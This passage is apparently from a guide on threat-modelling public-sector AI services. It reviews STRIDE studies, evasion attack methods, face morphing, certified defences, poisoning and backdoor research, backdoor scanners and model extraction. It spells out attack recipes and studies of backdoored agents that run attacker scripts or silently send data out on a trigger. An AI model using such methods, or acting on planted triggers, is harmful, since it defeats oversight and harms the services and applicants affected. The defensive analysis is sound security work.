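Scandariato and colleagues ran the first measured study of STRIDE, with master's students in computer science at a Belgian university. In the main part, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two experts then counted correct threats (TP), incorrect ones (FP) and ones the team had overlooked (FN). The study reports two averages:

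precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 0.81

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 0.36

About four in five of the threats that teams wrote down were genuine, but the teams missed nearly two-thirds of those they should have found. They found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Sixteen more students later analysed a version of the system with some security controls in place and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.31 and 0.5 threats an hour.

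Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Spending longer did not reliably help. Students found the method fairly easy and did not realise how much they had missed, which should worry anyone who has to sign off the result. They overlooked denial of service most often, and about half of the repudiation threats they identified were wrong.

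Professionals may do better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, reports that a STRIDE team documented 27 threats, at about three correct threats an hour. The researchers marked none as incorrect, but 15 had too little information to judge. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports 2.5 correct threats an hour for teams that examined each element separately and 3.57 for teams that examined each interaction, meaning a data flow and the two elements it connects. The second group's results varied so much that the difference is weak evidence for changing method.

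These figures suggest that a department should plan for a full analysis to take days and treat its first list of threats as incomplete. For an important service, having two teams work separately and then compare lists would be a sensible precaution.

None of these studies concerned AI, and STRIDE's recall is probably even lower for attacks on models. Scandariato and colleagues identified overlooked threats using a catalogue written for ordinary software, so a team could have achieved 100% recall without knowing what an evasion attack is. Shostack doubted that a STRIDE analysis would reveal perturbation attacks, which are evasion attacks that make small changes to an input, unless the analysts had special training.

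His example also shows how the diagram helps analysts see who could carry out an attack. One of Microsoft's documents described an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reports a healthy patient as ill, and said that this needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and objected that the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the clinic's database. In the grants service, however, the same kind of attack needs no special privileges, because the attacker supplies the document. Analysts therefore need the diagram as well as the training to know that the attack exists.

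### Disagreements over types

Specialists classify the same attacks differently:

| Attack | Marshall and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Elevation of privilege or denial of service, depending on the variant | Spoofing | Not in their mapping |
| Data poisoning | Like an infected computer, or denial of service | Tampering, sometimes spoofing | Tampering |
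| Model extraction | Tampering or information disclosure, with a question mark | Information disclosure | Not in their mapping |
| Prompt injection | Not listed | Elevation of privilege | Elevation of privilege |

Shostack would classify evasion as tampering, which brings the number of STRIDE categories for this one attack to four. Threats to other kinds of systems can also fit more than one category. For example, the Government Cyber Unit classifies clearing logs as repudiation, although clearing them also means tampering with a data store.

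The STRIDE category a team gives a threat hardly matters for finding it. For example, a team that has written "an applicant words a false claim so that the classifier scores it low" has found the threat, even if it is unsure how to categorise it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, allows a threat more than one type, which avoids arguments over the category.

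The choice of category can affect how a team responds to a threat. If a team files hidden instructions under tampering, it will tend to think of signatures and encryption, which protect data from outsiders but do nothing about text that the applicant wrote. If it files them under elevation of privilege, the natural response is to limit what the agent's tools can do, which is more useful. The category can also lead a team to refer a threat to the wrong people. Marshall and colleagues class membership inference as a privacy issue and leave the response to privacy staff. In a department where nobody has told the privacy team, no one would then be responsible for the threat.

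Counts of threats by type are also unreliable. If a report lists nine tampering threats and two spoofing threats for a service, the difference may reflect the analyst's habits more than the service.

### Language models that draft threat models

A language model can read a description of a system and list threats in minutes. The best measurement so far of how well this works is in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* by Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026). They used two applications that other people had deliberately built with security flaws for practice, containing 70 known flaws in total. They gave the diagrams and descriptions to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE from fixed rules. An expert then checked whether each known flaw matched a listed threat.

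ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%) and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). The difference was largest for the ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support, where ThreMoLIA's best runs covered all ten and Microsoft's tool covered none. This supports Shostack's doubt, at least when STRIDE is applied as a fixed set of rules.

The test favoured ThreMoLIA in several ways. The tool's developers ran it, and the total of 65 includes the combined results of two differently prompted runs on the larger application. With only the better of those runs, the total would have been 61. Both applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them. Most importantly, the score did not penalise irrelevant or mistaken threats, so a tool could do well by listing every threat imaginable, and an official would have to read the whole list.

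*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) describes mistakes that language models made when labelling threats with STRIDE types. Some answers were empty, some used types that STRIDE does not have, and others gave an explanation that contradicted the label. A reader who knows STRIDE would spot these mistakes at once, but would find it harder to notice that a plausible list of threats is missing an important one.

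*ThreatGPT* (Zisad, 2025) presents a threat-modelling assistant for public-safety systems such as traffic control and emergency response. The user describes a component and chooses a framework, and a language model given more than 50 example threat models writes a new one. The assistant is meant for safety officers and policymakers without security expertise, which is a concern because they are the least able to notice when a threat model is incomplete.

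A department can get most of the benefit by having its own team search for threats first, then running the model two or three times to see what it adds. It should choose the model carefully, because a full description of the grants service, with its trust boundaries and known weaknesses, is close to a set of instructions for attacking the service. Staff should not paste that description into a free chatbot.

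### Choosing STRIDE, OCTAVE or both

STRIDE is enough when the team has a diagram of one system, knows what the system is for, and wants to know how someone could attack it. For instance, if the grants department replaces the agent's email tool, a few hours applying STRIDE to the new tool and its data flows is enough, because the consequences of a misdirected email have not changed.

OCTAVE Allegro suits an organisation that does not yet know which of its information matters most, or that cannot diagram the internals of the systems it has bought. A small council with a dozen hosted AI products could use it to decide which ones to examine more closely. It also prompts the team to consider information in paper files, staff memories and forgotten copies at suppliers, which a STRIDE analysis will cover only if someone has included them in the system diagram.

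A new service that affects people's money or rights justifies using both STRIDE and Allegro. The department would start with Allegro's first three steps, up to the list of containers. It would then apply STRIDE to the diagram to find threats, and use Allegro's questionnaires for containers the diagram leaves out. Finally, it would use Allegro's sixth step to record how each threat would affect the public and the department. No published trial appears to support this division of work, which is based on each method's weaknesses. Allegro's questionnaires can miss hidden instructions. A STRIDE table would list both hidden instructions and an overloaded website, but wouldn't show which would do more harm.

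## Judging attacks that alter a model's inputs, and the defences

Using STRIDE, the grants team listed threats including an evasion attack, in which an applicant words a false claim so that the fraud classifier gives it a low score. Before ranking this threat, the team needs to know how feasible the attack is and how well the available defences work. Most research on evasion attacks concerns photographs, and some of its results do not apply to application forms.

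### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, whereas an evasion attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase it. Let f be the model, x a genuine input, y the correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

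where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The L∞ size is the biggest change to any single number in the input. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The one-step method, called the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

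x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Altering a model's inputs works on images because tiny changes add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a slight change to each number moves the model's score by 0.0001, together the changes move it by about 15, and nobody looking at the picture would notice them. A form with 20 fields gives the attacker far fewer numbers to change.

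The iterated method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Proj keeps each number within ε of its original value. The iterated method is slower but usually stronger, because the best direction changes as the input moves.

Both methods need the model's weights. Attackers without them can query the model instead. Square Attack makes random changes to an input and keeps those that move the model's score in the attacker's favour, while HopSkipJump needs only the model's final decisions. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses its gradients to alter an input, and submits that input to the real model, hoping that both models have the same weakness. A gang attacking the grants service would have too few labelled applications to train a good substitute,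 unless someone leaked the case archive to it.

### Why size limits do not suit forms

The limit ε approximates what a person would notice, since a photograph that has barely changed still looks the same. But nobody compares a grant application with an unaltered original, so the applicant can change some fields as much as they like if the result is believable. They cannot change other fields at all.

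In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used four public collections of loan and card-payment records to measure how much it matters whether altered records are valid. In one test, an iterated attack altered loan records to try to change a model's predictions about which borrowers would default. The attack ignored the rules of lending, so nearly all the altered records were impossible. In many, the monthly payment did not match the loan's size, interest rate and length. On average, only 3.7 altered records both changed the prediction and passed the validity checks.

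The researchers then built the payment formula into the attack and let it change only fields that a borrower controls, such as income and the loan's purpose. The count rose to 2,832 out of roughly 26,800 test loans. A department that tested its classifier only with the cruder attack would have wrongly concluded that its validity checks made the classifier safe.

The online-payment records gave the opposite result. An attack that kept the records valid changed 93.7 predictions on average, but only 4.3 when the researchers restricted it to fields that a fraudster controls, because the model relied mainly on other information. The grants team should therefore find out which fields its classifier depends on. Applicants choose the project description, the amount requested and the staff numbers they claim. They have much less control over the firm's registration date or its history of past grants.

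These counts measure how sensitive a model is and do not forecast fraud. The attacks made small changes and did not account for what a change would cost the fraudster. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own attacks on lending models, which leave out borrowers' incentives and lenders' checks.

Number-plate readers and document readers need different assumptions about what an attacker can change. A driver has to alter a physical plate, and the change must still work despite distance, dirt and camera angle. That rules out most invisible changes, but a strip of tape that turns a 3 into an 8 may be enough. Someone who uploads a scanned document controls every pixel the system receives, so invisible, mathematically calculated changes are more realistic there.

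### Face morphing and passports

A morph is a single photograph that blends two or more people's faces. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that if a passport office prints a morph of two people in a passport, both can travel on it, because a border officer will see a resemblance to either of them and face-recognition software will give either a similarity score high enough to match. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients, since phone apps can make morphs. Morphs work best when the two people are of the same sex and of similar age and race.

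Better face recognition has not solved the problem. *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a May 2026 Biometric Update report, describes results for five leading developers. Their software's overall miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but its vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. This is not very surprising, because a morph resembles both people.

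Agencies can add a detector for morphed photographs. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a known genuine one, such as a picture taken at a border gate. In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had been trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The attacker chooses the software, so the lower figure is safer for planning. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% across different kinds of morph. In the May 2026 report, a leading differential detector still caught about 72% while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs.

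A detector's usefulness depends on how common morphs are. If a border crossing handles 10,000 travellers a day and one of them carries a morphed passport, a detector with those error rates will stop about 100 innocent travellers a day and catch the morph on about three days in four. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing evaluation of these detectors, compares them at a stricter setting of 0.3% false alarms. At that setting, a detector would stop about 30 innocent travellers a day but miss more morphs.

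Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. A 2018 report they cite describes activists who got a photomontage into a passport, so this attack is not limited to people smugglers. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the alarm threshold according to the risk and the number of cases staff can investigate. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes research on detectors that use video from border gates, and on software that reconstructs the accomplice's face from a morph.

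The most effective defence is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. An official can take the picture in person, or a secure booth can send it straight to the agency, provided the booth can distinguish a real face from a picture on a tablet. Some applicants may have to travel far to be photographed in person, which matters to an agency that has to serve everyone. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising trained photographers in places such as town halls and post offices.

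### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and adds the altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Formally, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the evasion attack described earlier. The developer has to rerun that attack as the weights change, so training takes several times as much computation.

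RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, tests such models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the results with those of ordinary models:

| Images and L∞ limit | Most robust model, normal accuracy | Same model, accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
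| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

A limit of 8/255 means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Even with changes this small, the best model on the leaderboard gets about a quarter of the small CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. This was the leading result when Bunzel wrote in July 2026, although the newest model listed dated from 2024.

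The last column somewhat overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the adversarially trained ones. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, adversarial training lowered normal accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A loss of that size would add more than 3,000 misclassified applications a year at the grants service, where each percentage point means another 400.

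Adversarial training may reduce accuracy less on data from forms. Zeng and colleagues scored their models with PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks rare bad cases above good ones. On the loan records, a random ranking would score about 0.20. The undefended model scored 0.308 on unaltered records and 0.105 under the realistic attack, which is worse than random. After adversarial training, it scored 0.316 under the same attack. The training also helped on two of the other three collections, though by less. The researchers trained and tested their models with closely related attacks, so a fraudster using a different kind of attack might have more success.

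Adversarial training does not guarantee protection. It makes the attacks used in training less effective, but it may not help against other kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the method scales poorly to larger models.

### Randomised smoothing and other certificates

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the best-known version, the software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

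Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change if the L2 size of the attacker's change is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

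R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, with two classes, a change of size d lowers the winning class's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). At d = 0.64 that share is exactly one half, and the predicted class could change.

The guarantee is narrower than it may appear. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 163 steps out of 255 in one colour value, or about 16 steps in each of 100 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values in the photograph, the radius covers less than half a step in each.

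Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large model, so the software estimates it by sampling. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies agree, a cautious lower estimate of pA is about 0.89, and the certified radius drops to about 0.61. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on their hardware. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but with only 100 the software gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can also cause this deliberately, which in a public service would send more cases to staff.

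Their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) raised that to 74%, and reached 64% at radius 1.0, with a normal accuracy of 79%. They used an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the 74% could easily be off by eight points either way.

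Another approach avoids sampling by designing the network so that its output can never change by more than K times the change in its input. If the winning margin is m, no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer, and the software can certify this in a single pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the largest such models so far, with up to two billion weights. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the best of them had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a normal accuracy of 41.0%. That is well behind smoothing, but the certificate is certain and takes little computation.

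Neither kind of certificate helps the grants service much. A team could smooth a classifier that reads forms, but the certificate would cover only small total changes across all the fields. It would not cover the kind of applicant the department is worried about, who claims 40 employees instead of 4.

### Input checks, detectors and outside evidence

Input checks take little effort and are worth having because they reject impossible values and contradictions, such as a firm whose accounts predate its registration, but they do little against an attacker who knows the rules. Zeng and colleagues also tested a statistical check that pulled any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It gave no reliable benefit, and on three of the four collections the model's average score under attack was lower with the check. The attack moved numbers by at most a tenth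 of a standard deviation, so most altered values would have stayed inside the limit.

A detector is a second model that looks for signs of manipulation. Detectors, including the morph detectors, usually work well on the kinds of manipulation in their training data but much less reliably on new ones. An attacker may also be able to fool both models at once by adding the detector's output to the loss that the attack optimises.

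Independent evidence does not depend on the altered input. The grants department can compare claimed staff numbers with payroll tax records, ask the bank who owns an account, or telephone a supplier named on an invoice. To defeat these checks, the attacker would have to corrupt the other source too, for example by running a real payroll for a fake firm, which costs money and leaves records. The checks are only as reliable as their sources, and they take staff time and need a legal basis for sharing data. A department that can't check everyone could check some applications at random as well as those with high scores, since a successful evasion attack produces a low score.

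### Why so many defences failed

Researchers have published defences against evasion for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken most of those they examined. The developers had often tested their defences against existing attacks, which were not designed to defeat them.

*Obfuscated gradients* are the classic way a defence can look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer rounds every input to the nearest of ten levels before it reaches the model. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. The test results look excellent, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there, or by using a method that only queries the model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that seven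 of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on this effect, and that researchers got past all seven at least in part. Earlier work had evaded ten detection methods.

Developers then began to attack their own defences, but often not hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences that had already been tested by their developers with tailored attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Because the RobustBench figures rely on AutoAttack, which is automated, this is a reason to treat them as upper limits on robustness.

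Breaking a defence can take only a few hours. One 2020 defence planted weaknesses in a model as bait, so that attacks would exploit them and be detected. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that used ordinary gradient descent and took two and a half hours from first reading the code, which the attackers considered a normal amount of time.

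These results are old, but defences are not much better in 2026. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, strength in practice and scalability across the attacks that matter for deployed models handling both images and text.

A sound evaluation starts with a written attacker profile. The testers then need an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works. If the developer changes the defence in response, the testers have to start again. They should try several attacks and count an input as safe only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs, with no overlap, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%.

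For forms, the testers should alter only the fields that an applicant controls and produce only valid applications. They should report normal accuracy alongside accuracy under attack. They can check the attack itself by removing the limit on how much it may change, because an attack that still fails when it can change everything is probably faulty. When a supplier reports that its product resists evasion, the department can ask who carried out the attacks, whether they knew about the defence and how long they spent.

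### Deciding whether evasion is a serious threat

For a particular system, the answer depends mainly on six questions:

1. **Does anyone gain from a wrong answer?** A false applicant to the grants service gains £8,000 on average. Few people would gain from fooling a model that sorts internal post.
2. **Can they change the information that the model relies on?** The team can retrain the classifier without the fields that applicants control and see how much accuracy it loses. A large loss means that the classifier is exposed.
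3. **What can they learn from each attempt, and how many attempts can they afford?** Grant applicants see only whether the department pays. A service that displays a risk score after every submission gives an attacker much more to work with.
4. **Will the altered input still serve its purpose?** A morph has to resemble both travellers, and a false application has to convince a grants officer as well as the classifier.
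5. **Does anyone check the facts by another route before the decision takes effect?** If the department confirms every firm's payroll before paying, a low fraud score gains the applicant little.
6. **How often could someone repeat a successful attack before anyone noticed?** A morphed passport serves a few people, while wording that fools the grants classifier would serve all 200 of a gang's invented firms.

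## Judging poisoning, model theft and data leakage, and the defences

An evasion attacker attacks a finished model. The grants team's threat list also includes people who corrupt what goes into building a model, copy the model, or use it to learn about the applicants in its training data. These attacks need different kinds of access, and some leave no trace the department could find.

### Three ways to poison a model

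In label flipping, the attacker changes the answers attached to the training examples but not the examples themselves. An intruder could do this in the grants archive or the solar-plant system.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model makes mistakes on inputs the attacker has chosen and works normally otherwise. A gang might want the classifier to pass one type of forged invoice. If the classifier then misjudged all 200 of the gang's applications, its accuracy over 40,000 applications would fall by only half a percentage point, which would probably go unnoticed.

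With a backdoor, the model makes the mistake only when the input contains a trigger. The gang could put an odd phrase into the project descriptions of some honest applications, wait for the department to pay them, and use the phrase in fraudulent ones after the next retraining. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, because the test cases do not contain the phrase.

### How past decisions could poison the fraud classifier

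When missed frauds enter the grants archive as honest cases, the error can grow from year to year. Suppose a gang submits 200 applications a year with the same style of forged invoice (the figures are invented). This year's classifier gives 120 of them low scores, and staff pay those without closer checks. Staff investigate the other 80, catch 60 and miss 20. The archive now holds 140 of the gang's applications labelled honest and 60 labelled fraudulent.

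A classifier that judged such invoices only by these records would put the chance of fraud at 60/200, or 30%. If staff investigate only applications that score above 50%, the following year's 200 all pass and are labelled honest. The archive then holds 340 records labelled honest and 60 labelled fraudulent, and the estimate falls to 15%. A real classifier weighs many features, so its estimate would not fall so predictably. The gang may not know that it is poisoning a model.

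The 2024 assessment for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology places feedback collection in a system's deployment phase and retraining in its maintenance phase. If different teams handle the two phases, neither may see the whole feedback loop.

The most useful fix is to record how each label arose. "Investigated and found honest" is evidence, whereas "never investigated" mostly reflects the old classifier's prediction, so training should give it less weight. The random checks that help against evasion are also useful here. Checking 1% of applications means 400 investigations a year, with an 87% chance of including at least one of the gang's 200 applications (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). An officer who recognises one forged invoice can then search the archive for others like it. If the forgery is good enough to fool the investigators too, the random checks will add more wrong labels.

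### The 250-document study

The grants service's language model is exposed to poisoning in a different way. Developers first train such models on huge amounts of public text, which anyone can add to, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase,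 then several hundred random word fragments.

The 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

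The backdoor that Souly and colleagues implanted in pretraining made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. It did not make the model leak data, approve anything or obey an attacker. An applicant who used such a trigger against the grants service would mostly spoil the handling of their own application. In the fine-tuning experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, but there the attacker had access to a much smaller and usually private data set. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened slowly as clean training continued.

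### What follow-up work found in 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many planted website comments would reach a training set. It found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulations, text extraction kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages tried would carry a planted comment into the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

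In one study, poisoned training data made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the heaviest dose raised that preference by 19 percentage points when measured after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. The smallest model kept more of the bias.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, implanted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent that encountered a trigger tried to download and run a script from the attacker's website. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the trigger rule as fact. One trigger was a file path containing the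 name "anthropic". Such a path might already exist on the target's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything there.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of prompts with a rare string of symbols as the trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests.

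These results do not mean that 250 documents can take over a government agent. A 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, and the researchers tried this only with the rare string and in a single training run. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the bias, while Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size. The behaviours they tested were too different to say which trend would hold for the much larger models that vendors sell. A department can reasonably treat a backdoor in a well-known vendor's model as possible but unlikely, and limit what the model could do if it had one. The grants agent cannot run commands, so this particular payload would fail.

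### Compromised model files and open-weight models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers that a department faces when it downloads a model. One is that an attacker may have put malware in the model's files, which runs when the model is loaded. Ordinary malware scanning is the first defence against this. The choice of file format also matters. Files in Python's "pickle" format, common for older models, can run commands as they load, whereas the newer "safetensors" format stores only numbers and their labels.

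The other danger is a backdoor in the weights, which a malware scanner will not detect because weights are just numbers. Anyone can take a respected open-weight model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result under a similar name. This attacker controls all the fine-tuning data, so does not need to get comments past anyone's filters.

*SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates the method on an open-weight agent, fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy carried a 2026 date and included an extra tool call that sent data out. The user saw the same reply either way. A buyer who tested the agent with 2025 dates would not have found the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as a type of computer code and an agency's name. The developer's own tests would be unlikely to contain both.

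### How well the defences against poisoning work

Provenance records show where each training example and label came from, who changed it and when. They suit the grants archive but work less well for web text, because a page from a reputable site may include a stranger's comment. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately or give less weight to pages where anyone can post.

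A digital signature on a model file proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, so checking the signature exposes a tampered copy on a download site. It does not help if the developer trained the model on poisoned data, because the signature on a backdoored model is just as valid.

Data screening removes suspicious examples before training. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so the filters barely distinguished the two. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact. Even a filter that catches 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents lets through 250.

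Robust training limits how much any one record can affect the result. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned record lands in only one part, so m poisoned records can change at most m votes. If 80 of 100 models vote "fraudulent" and 20 vote "honest", fewer than 30 poisoned records could not have changed the outcome. The drawback is that each model sees only a hundredth of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, the guarantee held for at least half the test images only up to nine inserted training images.

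Further training can also remove a backdoor, but a department should not count on it. The file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent survived three stages of clean training almost unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, though specialised methods have reduced some even when the defender did not know the trigger.

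### Scanning a model for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented scanner, which comes from Microsoft. The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 settings, and collects the output. It then looks for recurring strings and tests which of them make the model behave oddly when added to harmless questions.

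The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the grants department could not use it on the vendor's hosted model.

Other tests are less encouraging:

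- Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had made themselves. Their own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect one on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ internally.
- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that caught all three backdoored models in a small trial but marked all five clean ones as suspicious.
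- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, and in none of 16 once the attacker adapted to it.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, looked for triggers that are a meaning rather than a fixed string, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples and failed in more realistic ones.

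A scan is still worth running on a downloaded model because it takes little effort and may catch a careless attacker, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction is easiest to see with a simple classifier. Suppose the grants classifier multiplies each of 20 numerical fields by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud p. Then

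log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

An attacker who can submit any values x and see the exact p gets one linear equation from each query. There are 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model.

Copying a larger model takes more queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied simple models on two commercial services almost perfectly with between 650 and about 4,000 queries each. Language models are far too big to copy exactly this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. More commonly, an attacker trains a new model on the original's answers, which imitates the original's behaviour but does not reproduce its weights.

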